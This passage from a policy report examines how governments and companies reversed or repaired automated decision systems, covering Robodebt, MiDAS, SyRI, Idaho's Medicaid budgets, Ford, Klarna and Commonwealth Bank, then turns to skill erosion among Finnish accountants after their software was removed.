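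The claimants had asked Winmill for something closer to a reversal. Under their proposal, the cost of the staff-approved care plan would set the budget, and the old tool would calculate a figure only for people who wanted one. The department answered that this would need federal and state approval, might lead to waiting lists, and would take as many hours as putting in a new tool. Winmill refused because he thought it would delay the replacement. By January 2026, 14 years after the claimants sued, the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026).

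The claimants still made substantial gains. They got their old budgets back early in the case, and they gained access to the assessments used to set their budgets. But by protecting people from the system's worst effects, these gains also made the system tolerable for longer. The Idaho case is probably better described as a failed attempt to repair the system than as a slow reversal of automation.

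### Michigan: staff took the decisions back

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Among other things, the system compared claimants' reports with their employers'. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the claimant did not respond within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as an admission, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the file. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

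Claimants and the United Auto Workers, a trade union, sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August, 22 months after the launch and before any court had ruled on them. In a settlement in early 2017, the agency agreed to review the earlier cases and to have people decide whether there had been fraud.

That review produced some of the best figures available on how much human involvement reduces errors. The agency reported in August 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by computer alone had been wrong, as had 44% of another 22,589 findings in which employees had played some part. The error rate was far lower when employees were involved, but the two groups of findings may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still very high. Employees who work from cases flagged by a faulty system can repeat its mistakes, so returning the final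 decision to them was only part of the remedy.

The agency could do this because it still employed people who handled claims, although press accounts say it had laid off about a third of its staff around the time of the launch. Reversal was also much easier because the agency could turn off one function without losing the whole system. Redden and colleagues date the automated fraud assessments to 2013–2015, but the agency kept MiDAS for other work.

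Compensation took far longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of due process. The state agreed to pay $20 million later that year, seven years after the automated findings ended.

### Robodebt: debts without a legal basis

Australia's welfare agency bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds annual totals. From July 2016, the Robodebt scheme compared the two sets of income figures. If someone did not explain a difference, or could not find old payslips to do so, the system divided the annual income evenly across the fortnights.

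Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half, when she has no income. Averaging treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would calculate that she had been overpaid, and she would have to prove otherwise. The method could create a debt for anyone with irregular work, even if they had reported their income honestly.

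The legal objection was that a debt existed only if the person had been paid too much in particular fortnights, which an average could not establish. Some members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals said so in decisions from 2017. The agency did not appeal, but it kept using averages. Because those first-level decisions were unpublished and binding only in the case being decided, the agency could lose individual cases and continue with the rest.

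The government found it harder to limit the effect of a court case. Victoria Legal Aid brought one for Madeleine Masterton in February 2019, and the government wiped her debt before the court could rule. Legal Aid then brought another for Deanna Amato. During that case, the government asked the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and learned in September 2019 that the method was unlawful. The government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone on 19 November, three years and four months after the launch. Eight days later it consented to Federal Court orders that Amato's debt was invalid, and the scheme never went to a full trial.

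Stopping the automation mostly meant doing less work, because people had never handled the volume that automation made possible. Before the scheme, compliance officers had investigated far fewer mismatches, chosen partly because they looked worth the time. In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund about A$721 million to some 373,000 people, without first recalculating each debt by hand, which would have needed payslips or bank records going back years. A reversal is easier when people don't have to take over the extra work, provided that the work was not worth doing.

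The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its *Report* of July 2023. Unlike the court orders, the inquiry established that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. It could do so because it had powers to demand documents and question ministers. It also described how officials had withheld information from an ombudsman whose inquiry might have stopped the scheme in 2017.

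The commission reported more than three years after the refunds began, so it did not cause the reversal. It was useful because it explained why earlier warnings had failed. It recommended that agencies tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. Claimants also used evidence from the commission to challenge the government's earlier A$112 million class action settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

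### SyRI: a law that let the state look too closely

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (System Risk Indication), was a Dutch tool for choosing whom to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. Public bodies could ask for a project in a neighbourhood, usually a poor one. A separate organisation linked the bodies' records, which could cover employment, tax, housing, debts and benefits, and replaced names with codes. It then ran the files through a risk model. If someone matched the model, analysts at the social affairs ministry recovered the name and could send the bodies a risk report. An investigator still had to decide what to do with it.

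A group of civil rights organisations sued the Dutch state in 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in *NJCM and others v. the State of the Netherlands* that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. But the state had disclosed neither the model nor its risk indicators, so people could not know how the system used their data or check the result, and the law offered too few safeguards to make up for that. The court declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect, about six years after they were introduced.

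The government did not appeal, and it stopped using the system. Stopping was easy because SyRI had run in only a handful of places, and the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that its projects had not uncovered any fraud. Investigators lost a source of leads but could go on with ordinary checks and tips, so there was little human work to rebuild. However, the Dutch parliament later passed a law on data sharing between public bodies that opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI".

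The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was separate from SyRI, though some accounts merge the two. In the scandal, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. It also used a risk model, which considered whether applicants were Dutch citizens, but the harshness came as much from officials and from an all-or-nothing reading of the law. Journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The SyRI judgment did not concern or end the tax administration's system, and the parents' losses are not evidence of what SyRI did.

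### Judging the procedure or judging the accuracy

Idaho is the only one of the five cases in which a judge examined in detail whether the system produced good answers. In Arkansas, the ruling did not depend on the errors the lawyers found. In The Hague, the judges could not test the model because the state had kept it secret. Michigan's error rates came from the agency's own review, after the system had stopped. Robodebt is a mixed case because its legal and factual faults were almost the same. Average income is poor evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, so it could not prove a debt.

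Lawyers have good reason to argue that a system's procedure is unfair rather than that its results are inaccurate. Proving inaccuracy requires the system's data, its code and experts who can interpret them, while a procedural argument may require only proof that a person could not find out how the agency had reached its decision, so secrecy weakens the defendant's case. In Houston, Texas, a school district used a company's confidential algorithm to judge teachers. According to the AI Now Institute, the company let the teachers' expert examine the algorithm only under tight restrictions, and the expert's conclusion that the scores could not be explained strengthened the teachers' claim of unfair procedure.

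A win on procedural grounds can be short-lived because the fault is often easy to correct. Arkansas made its algorithm lawful again in less than five months, with a few hearings and no change to the formula. A due process ruling lasts longer because the agency has to explain its decisions and make appeals work, but a better-documented algorithm might pass. A privacy ruling like the one on SyRI leaves room for a new law with more safeguards. Robodebt's problem was the hardest to fix because better notices could not make averaged income valid evidence of a debt. The government would have needed parliament to change what counted as a debt.

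The AI Now Institute also warned that arguments about a lack of notice might become harder to win as such systems spread and people come to accept them. That seems right, because an agency that has learned from Arkansas will announce its algorithm properly. A claimant will then have to challenge the algorithm itself, which costs much more.

### What legal force cost, and whether anything cheaper would have worked

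Just to reach the settlement in Idaho, the claimants' side spent more than $40,000 on a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disability, and their lawyers and paralegals worked over 2,000 hours. The court ordered the state to pay $400,234 in legal fees in 2016 and another $115,380 later. Winning parties can recover such costs, but only after someone has covered them for years. Eppink called it a lucky coincidence that the families found him when he had time, and that he was naive enough to ask how the state had calculated their budgets.

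This was a spreadsheet. A system with millions of learned parameters would probably need more expert time, though current AI tools might make it easier to search documents and test a model.

Delay did more harm than the legal bills. In Arkansas, most people in the programme had no protection for the first 28 months. Robodebt kept raising debts for more than two years after tribunal members called the method unlawful. Litigation can also delay repairs. An Idaho official testified that the department had planned to test its budget tool regularly, but that lawyers advised it to stop any testing or improvement during the case. This was presumably because a test that found errors would have helped the other side.

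Eppink concluded that "decades-long class actions by indigent families" are no way to govern AI in public programmes, and argued for federal rules and enforcement. Judge Winmill reached a similar view after more than 13 years on the case, writing that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise complex settlements meant to reform whole departments.

In at least three of the cases, there is strong evidence that the agencies would not have changed course without compulsion. Arkansas tried to get around the ban within a week. Idaho refused to disclose its formulas until a judge ordered it to, and then proposed notices that the court rejected as inadequate. Australia's government had internal legal warnings, tribunal decisions and years of bad press, but it sought the Solicitor-General's opinion only when it faced a test case it could not easily get rid of. In Michigan, the timing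 suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but public criticism was also growing, so the agency might have changed course without the lawsuit. The Dutch government defended SyRI in court until it lost.

Legal compulsion was slow, but it was much better than nothing, and it often brought quick relief to the people who sued. Interim orders protected the Arkansas claimants within two weeks. Courts were bad at rebuilding the process afterwards. A judge can simply forbid a calculation, but cannot easily supply a lawful replacement, a federal approval or a staff of trained assessors. Legal force works best for starting a reversal, and the agencies that reversed most cleanly, in Michigan and the Netherlands, still had people doing much of the surrounding work.

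### What a court needs before it can act

A court normally needs an identifiable decision, a claimant whom the decision injured, a defendant responsible for it, and a rule that the defendant broke.

The benefits cases had all four, although sometimes with difficulty. Each Idaho family received a notice stating its budget, and each Australian received a demand for a specific debt, so they had a decision they could show to a lawyer. If a system only nudges an official towards a stricter reading of a file, there may be no separate decision to challenge, and the person affected may not know that a computer was involved. Even in Idaho, the programme had used automated budgets for several years before the people in it found out.

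The injury has to belong to someone who can sue and whose claim is still live. The Australian government cancelled Masterton's debt, which removed the injury and the chance of a ruling. Class actions make that tactic harder, as do laws that let organisations sue in the public interest. The organisations that sued over SyRI did not have to prove that the system had picked out a particular person.

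Responsibility is easy to assign when one agency sets the budgets, but much harder when that agency relies on a contractor, a publisher or a federal funder. In Idaho, the company that owned the new assessment could make the settlement fail, though it was not a party to the case. In Arkansas, the federal office that ruled out using the nurses' judgement was not a defendant.

The need for a broken rule is the most limiting of the four conditions. A system can make people worse off, or leave an institution unable to do its own work, without breaking any law. None of the five judgments required an agency to keep staff who can do the job by hand, because no claimant had a right to that. Where such a duty exists, it usually comes from safety or continuity rules in particular industries.

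### The law in late 2026

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

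The word "solely" leaves a gap, because an organisation can have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in the *SCHUFA* case in December 2023. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. The Hague court had left open a similar question about SyRI's risk reports. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles by which a system used their data. This gives people some of what the Idaho families had to sue for.

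In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to state when organisations may make solely automated decisions about people, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The new wording would also make clear that automation can count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This matters for reversal because a company would not have to show that human decision-making was impractical before it automated.

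The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most of the grounds that data protection law allows for other uses of personal data, as long as they tell people, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which should exclude rubber-stamping by a person. Overall, the Act moves the protection from before the decision to after it. A person who wants a human judgement must usually ask for one, and the organisation needs somebody able to give it.

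The EU's AI Act goes further into how organisations run their systems. It classes many uses in public benefits, hiring and education as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them safely. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. If these duties had applied in Arkansas, the department would have found it hard to defend a formula that none of its staff could explain.

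These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties require people who can stop a system, but they don't require enough people to do its work once it has stopped, so an office could comply with a few trained supervisors and no one else who remembers how to do the job.

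The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Claimants there still depend mostly on due process, the law on how agencies make rules, and statutes for particular fields or states. Due process binds only the government, so it does not help someone turned down by a private employer or landlord.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit organisations filed a much broader lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced AI models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, Claims Journal, 2026).

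The defendants are easy to name, but the other three elements are harder. The suit challenges a whole line of development rather than a decision about anyone in particular, and the gravest harm it describes has not happened. Under California's unfair competition law, private claimants must also show that the practice they are challenging caused them to lose money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet that test by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice, so the case may not fail at the first step. If the suit succeeded, it would stop companies from building new models, but it would not return any work to people, because the systems already in use would remain in use.

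## Companies that brought people back: corporate reports and surveys

A company can give work back to people without a court order, and several say they have done so because AI did the work badly. Three well-known examples are the carmaker Ford, the Swedish payments company Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. All three hired or kept people to work alongside their AI, and none announced that it was switching the AI off. These are therefore partial reversals at most, although headlines called them reversals.

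| Company | What prompted the change | Time before the change | Who did the work | What AI kept doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Recalls and poor quality | Gradual, over three years to June 2026 | Former employees, engineers from suppliers, promoted staff | Inspecting parts on assembly lines |
| Klarna | Worse customer service | Just over a year | New freelancers, two at first | Answering customers |
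| Commonwealth Bank | A union challenge and rising call volumes | Less than four weeks after it confirmed job cuts | The 45 employees whose jobs it had planned to cut | Screening incoming calls |

### Ford: hiring experience it had let go

In June 2026, Ford's executives told reporters that the company had hired 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*). Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had "mistakenly" expected that introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would be enough to produce good products. Quartz (2026), citing the BBC, reported that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could use their knowledge.

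Ford could tell from its own recalls that something was wrong. They were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and in July 2025 it broke the record for the most recalls by a carmaker in a single year.

Many reports said that Ford had "rehired" the 350. In a statement printed in Rosenholtz's *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it added them "through internal promotions or new talent". Rogelberg describes them as a mix of former employees and people from suppliers. Without a breakdown, the number who returned could be anything from a few dozen to most of them. It is also unclear whether any of them had lost a job to AI.

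The veterans run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs, train junior staff and reprogram the AI tools that had underperformed. Ford has also kept expanding automated inspection. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check hose and electrical connections, among other things, and alert a worker when one looks wrong. A camera can check whether a hose is fitted as the design requires, but Ford seems to have brought people back mainly to find designs that will fail even when the factory builds them perfectly.

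The results look good so far. Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new-car quality, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the improvement was saving hundreds of millions of dollars. But the company still expected more than $1 billion in warranty and material costs in 2026, and Rosenholtz noted that it might recall more vehicles than in 2025 even if it issued fewer recalls. Recalls are slow to reflect improvements in quality because they often involve cars built years earlier.

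The engineers may not deserve all the credit. In 2023 Ford also put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under one manager, and it has since improved its AI tools. These changes overlapped, so the survey ranking can't separate their effects.

Ford is still an encouraging case for companies that have lost their own experts. It had three years to find people with the right experience, and it found them at its suppliers and among its former staff. Finding them would be harder if many companies wanted the same engineers at once.

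### Klarna: two freelancers and a growing chatbot

In early 2024 Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, launched a customer service chatbot using OpenAI's technology and said it did the work of 700 agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that he promised customers would always be able to reach a person.

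Despite the headlines, Klarna had taken on only two freelance agents, in a trial that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Siemiatkowski suggested that some future agents might be Klarna customers. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, later wrote that Klarna had "rehired some of its human customer service staff", but Ivanova's article describes new freelancers, not returning employees. A spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, the company was still not replacing people who left.

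Klarna could add people easily because it had never removed them completely. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024, it repeated text from help pages and quickly passed him to a human. He called it "a filter to get to customer support". Klarna therefore still used its procedures for human support every day, and new agents could join a service that was already running.

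Days after the Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines and said that AI was getting more customer service work, not less, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. His later figures also show the chatbot taking on more work during the year of Klarna's supposed reversal. According to CX Dive (2025), he told investors in November 2025 that the chatbot did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million.

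These are Klarna's own estimates, and the company has an interest in impressing investors. Still, it would be odd to inflate them if it were retreating from AI. Its results for the end of 2025 show the same trend, with 49% fewer employees than three years earlier and roughly double the revenue. On 17 November 2026, Klarna announced a personal assistant that can handle returns and restaurant bookings (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026).

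Klarna is better described as repairing its service than as reversing its automation. It made sure that dissatisfied customers could reach a person, which has some value, but it did not return most of the work to people.

### Commonwealth Bank: 45 jobs saved, then far more cut

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank put an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line. The bot works out what a caller wants and passes the call to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. On 29 July the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs as it shifted some tasks to AI (Reuters, 2025).

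According to ITPro, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Divided among 45 jobs, that is about 44 calls per job each week, or nine per working day. Unless those calls were unusually long, this does not look like enough work for 45 full-time jobs, so the cuts were hard to justify even on the bank's own figure.

The staff also disputed the figure. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, they said calls were increasing and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank withdrew the cuts before a hearing scheduled for 25 August. The bank apologised, told Information Age that it "should have been more thorough", and let the 45 workers choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank or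 taking redundancy.

Bringing people back was about as easy as it can be in this case, because the employees were still available, knew the work and made up less than 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff. If the bank had discovered its mistake a year later, many of them would probably have found other jobs.

The bank has since cut many more jobs. *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (Information Age, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 cuts that year. The bank replied that more than 500 people whose roles it had cut that year had moved into other roles there. It described the latest round as "structural and operational" changes, so it is unclear how many of the jobs went to AI. Offshoring is another possible explanation, as the union accused the bank of advertising similar roles in India, which the bank denied.

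The later cuts show that the bank's 2025 reversal did little to protect its other staff. Many of these cuts fell on technology staff, so they are not evidence that the bank eliminated the 45 call centre jobs after all. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks, which had cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025, according to AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026).

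### Legal force inside a company

Commonwealth Bank's statement that its error "meant the roles were not redundant" has legal significance. Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a dismissal is a genuine redundancy only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job because its operations have changed. The employer must also carry out any consultation that its workplace agreement requires, and consider whether it could reasonably move the person to another role. If a redundancy is not genuine, the employee may be able to claim unfair dismissal.

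Rising call volumes and overtime are good evidence that a call centre still needs its staff. The bank union's members could see both from their desks, whereas people who lost benefits in Arkansas and Idaho needed lawyers and experts to find out how a formula had treated them. A union can therefore help discover that automation is failing, as well as press the employer to respond.

The bank gave in before the commission ruled, so it is unknown whether the union would have won. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that the union credited pressure from employees for the reversal. The bank also needed people to answer the phones and might have kept at least some of the 45 for that reason alone. But it had gone ahead with the cuts while calls were apparently rising, and changed course only after the dispute.

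The redundancy test protects people only while the employer still needs a person to do the job, so it helps mainly when a company automates too early. Once a voice bot can handle the calls well, the same law allows the bank to dismiss the staff, provided that it consults them and considers other roles for them.

China's law can be stricter about an employer's reasons. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company switched to AI and dismissed a worker who had collected map data by hand. An arbitration panel awarded him compensation because adopting AI was the company's own business decision, and so not the kind of major change in circumstances that would justify ending his contract. A ruling like this makes it more expensive to replace people with AI, but it doesn't require the company to give them the work back.

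Many European countries have works councils, elected employee bodies that management must inform and consult. In Germany, a dismissal is void unless the employer has first heard the works council. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that a revised EU directive will require consultation before decisions such as AI layoffs, backed by financial penalties. Consultation gives staff a chance to point out work that managers have overlooked, ideally before the people who do it have gone, but the company can still proceed if it disagrees.

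Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without proving that their jobs have disappeared. Large employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but they do not have to show that the AI works. American employees would often need a union contract to get the protection that the bank's staff used in Australia.

Even under good labour law, there is no dismissal to challenge when Klarna chooses not to replace people who leave. The reason an employer gives for job cuts also affects how easily a union can challenge them. ITPro reported that the Commonwealth Bank's announcement in 2025 was the first time the Finance Sector Union had been told of job cuts because of AI. Because the bank tied the cuts to one bot and one claim about call volumes, the union could check the claim. It has much less to check when an employer cites "structural and operational" changes.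 An employer that learns from the 2025 dispute might say less about AI.

### What the surveys can tell us

Managers rehire discreetly because shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts, according to Lucy Beaumont of SHL, a British company that sells employment tests. In an Associated Press article for workers whose former employers ask them to return, Bussewitz (2026) reported that the practice is nicknamed the "AI boomerang" and that nobody knows how common it is.

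Beaumont said that two years earlier the question was whether companies would reverse automation at all, and that they are now doing so. Her impression suggests that reversals have become more common, but it doesn't measure how often they happen. Two other companies, Robert Half and Forrester, offer partial evidence about what employers have done and what they regret.

Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and healthcare told Robert Half, a staffing firm, that they had eliminated jobs in AI-linked cutbacks and then hired people to do the same or similar work. They said the work needed human oversight and skills such as quality control and managing relationships. Hiring managers should know whom they have hired, so this is decent evidence that reversals occur in several industries. But "similar work" is broad enough to include a company that dismisses ten bookkeepers and hires one person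 to check the AI's accounts.

The most quoted numbers come from Forrester, a research and advisory firm. According to Stan, Forrester reports that 55% of employers regret laying people off for AI, and it expects companies to quietly reverse half of all such layoffs. Employers can regret a layoff without hiring anyone, however, and the forecast doesn't show how many layoffs have already been reversed.

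Forrester also expects the jobs to return offshore or at much lower pay. A job that moves from Ohio to Manila goes to someone else, so Stan's headline about companies rehiring the people AI replaced at lower pay doesn't describe the offshore jobs. Offshoring does return the work to a human, but the person who lost the job doesn't get it back, and the company may have lost what that person knew about how things were done.

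Beaumont said that many people do not want to return to a company that laid them off, and that those who would consider it ask for more money. This seems to conflict with Forrester's account, but both could be right. An employer that needs a particular person's knowledge may have to pay extra for it, while one that needs only someone who can follow a script can look for the cheapest worker. Ford's search for veterans resembles the first situation, and much customer service work may be closer to the second.

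All three companies benefit if employers believe they fired people too hastily and now need help. SHL sells tools for assessing job candidates, Robert Half earns money when companies hire, and Forrester sells advice to managers who are worried about decisions like these. This interest may affect which questions they ask and which answers they promote, though it doesn't make their claims false. Bill Driscoll of Robert Half says that critical thinking and creativity are things that "AI just can't replicate", but his firm sells those skills, and AI's abilities are changing quickly.

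Self-reports would have weaknesses even if a neutral body collected them. An employee usually knows whether the company asked them back, but may not know why it let them go. The employer knows why, but may blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, because that sounds more modern than saving money. If AI was never doing the work, hiring someone to do it again does not reverse automation. A survey limited to people in work would also miss anyone who lost a job to AI and has not found another, which would make returning look more common than it is. Payroll records that covered the same tasks before and after automation would be much better evidence.

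The interviews in Bussewitz's article are perhaps more useful than the percentages. Betsy Summers of Forrester said that companies often overlook work outside people's formal job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Experts also told Bussewitz that companies often document their procedures poorly, even for tasks like bookkeeping and data processing. That would make automation fail more often and make it harder to reverse. If the only person who knew how to do a job has left, a new employee has no manual procedure to fall back on.

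### Why companies can find this easier than governments

In the public benefits cases, the harm fell mainly on claimants, who could not go elsewhere. Cutting someone's home care even saved the agency money. Ford, by contrast, had to pay for its own recalls, and Klarna could lose customers. When a company bears the cost of bad automation, it has a reason to look for problems and fix them without being sued. This fits Chappidi and Singh's finding that practitioners mentioned development problems and resource limits far more often than ethical or legal concerns.

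The incentive works only when the harm reaches the company. An employer whose hiring software rejects good applicants may never notice, because it does not see how they would have performed. When most of the harm falls on other people, as it does here on the applicants, a private company has little more reason to correct itself than the Arkansas agency had.

Companies also had more freedom over how to use people. Klarna could hire freelancers as soon as it wanted them, while Arkansas faced federal objections to letting nurses set care hours. People who could do the work were also still available. The bank's staff were still at work, Klarna's human support was still running, and Ford could recruit from its suppliers. These cases provide little evidence about whether people keep their abilities after years of leaving a task to a machine.

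### Do companies correct their own mistakes?

Some evidence supports the optimistic view that companies will try AI, discover where it falls short and bring people back, so losing the ability to reverse is not much of a worry. Ford and Klarna both admitted publicly, without a court forcing them to, that they had relied too heavily on technology or given too much weight to cost. Companies also sometimes drop a system altogether. McDonald's stopped using AI to take drive-through orders after three years of mistakes that included adding bacon to ice cream, Ivanova reported. Most of its restaurants had never used the system, so plenty of people still knew how to take an order.

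But companies do not always stop when results are disappointing. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, which Ivanova also cites, only one in four AI projects had delivered the expected return. Even so, 64% said that the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit. IBM sells AI products and consulting, so it may like the message that companies need help, but a low success rate is not an obvious thing for it to advertise. If most chief executives fear falling behind, a company could keep a mediocre system just because its competitors have one.

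The sceptical view is that these companies stopped automating where their current tools fell short and will continue when the tools improve. Klarna's case strongly supports this view. The company admitted that quality had suffered, hired a couple of people and gave the chatbot more work in the same year. Its complaint was about a chatbot from early 2024, and models have become much more capable since then. The Commonwealth Bank's case supports the view less clearly, because the reasons for its later cuts are disputed.

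It is unclear whether Ford's return to human expertise will last. Rosenholtz thinks the veterans are temporarily back "to train their own replacements", since part of their job is to improve the AI, and Farley has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers. But the veterans also teach junior engineers, and Ford says it wants the next generation to be able to prevent faults. If the training works, Ford will have people who can question the AI's output after the veterans retire, but if the juniors mostly learn to accept the improved tools' recommendations, it will have to find another 350 veterans, and there may be fewer to hire.

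## Workplace studies and experiments: whether remaining staff can still do the work

Ford, Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could all find people who had kept up similar work. But staff who have left a task to a machine for years may no longer be able to do it when their organisation hands it back. This loss of ability through lack of practice is called skill erosion, and it is hard to study because employers rarely test people on work they have stopped doing. In 2016, researchers interviewing Finnish accountants about automation found a clear example by accident.

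### An accounting firm removes its software

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp to protect its identity, has nearly 1,000 employees and does accounting for other companies. This includes fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how much value buildings, vehicles and machines lose each year. The work is awkward in Finland because a company may write off one amount in its accounts and a different amount in its tax return. If a client writes off €10,000 of a machine's price in its accounts but only €8,000 in its tax return, an accountant has to record the remaining €2,000 and carry it forward. If nobody does this for a few years, the two sets of figures diverge, and it becomes hard to find where the mismatch began.

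AccComp had a specialised program that calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues wrote in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) that the firm used it for "over a decade", from 2005 to 2015. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), they put the start at 2008, which makes seven years. Seven years is probably right, because the second paper draws on more interviews (25, with 16 people), including further ones with the manager who oversaw the program's introduction.

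In 2015 senior managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard accounting system for the whole firm. There was no scandal, lawsuit or defect. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to calculating depreciation in spreadsheets. Replacing the firm's accounting system therefore reversed the automation of fixed-asset accounting, though apparently nobody had planned that.

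The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed. "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically," one of them said. For example, it automatically allocated the depreciation differences, the €2,000 in the example. An accountant recalled that the people choosing the new package had left this function out as a "luxury feature" without knowing what it was.

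Nobody took over the job, and no one noticed until the balance sheets stopped matching. In the 2023 paper, the tax agency and clients started asking about mismatches some months after the switch. In the 2018 paper, an accountant remembers noticing the problem after a year, and the researchers say the differences had gone unallocated for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all.

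### Why nobody noticed the loss

The old program almost never made mistakes, so the accountants' work looked as good as ever while their knowledge faded. Tax officials asked fewer questions than before, and the program had often prepared an answer that an accountant could copy into the reply. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used that function.

AccComp's one precaution was to appoint an accountant as "key user", who attended outside training and then taught the others. One colleague admitted to not paying attention in these sessions, because the rules were already "thought out behind the software". Managers encouraged the rest of the team to attend outside courses but did not require it, and they never tested anyone's skills. The key user was unhappy about losing the program and left soon after the decision. The team leader began to see how much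 the others had forgotten only after the key user had left.

Some of the accountants had never fully learned the work. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described one accountant who had lost the skill and another who had never done the work by hand. In a later paper, they reported that four people had experienced skill erosion first-hand, but they used the term broadly enough to include skills that never developed. At least two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the program arrived, and they could handle ordinary cases but had never learned to handle difficult ones.

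If automation is reversed, people who once knew a task can refresh their memory, but people who never learned it need full training and someone to give it. Yet even the accountant who had done the work before the program arrived did not notice the missing allocations for about a year.

### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill as a feedback loop. People can make a burdensome task easier by getting better at it, which is slow, or by letting software do it, which helps immediately. Once the software has proved reliable, they no longer follow what it does, keep up with the rules or check its output. Their skill declines, so doing the task by hand becomes harder than before, and relying on the software becomes even more attractive.

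Managers' decisions create a second feedback loop. Because the software saves time and produces no visible errors, managers see no business case for enforcing training, so staff practise even less.

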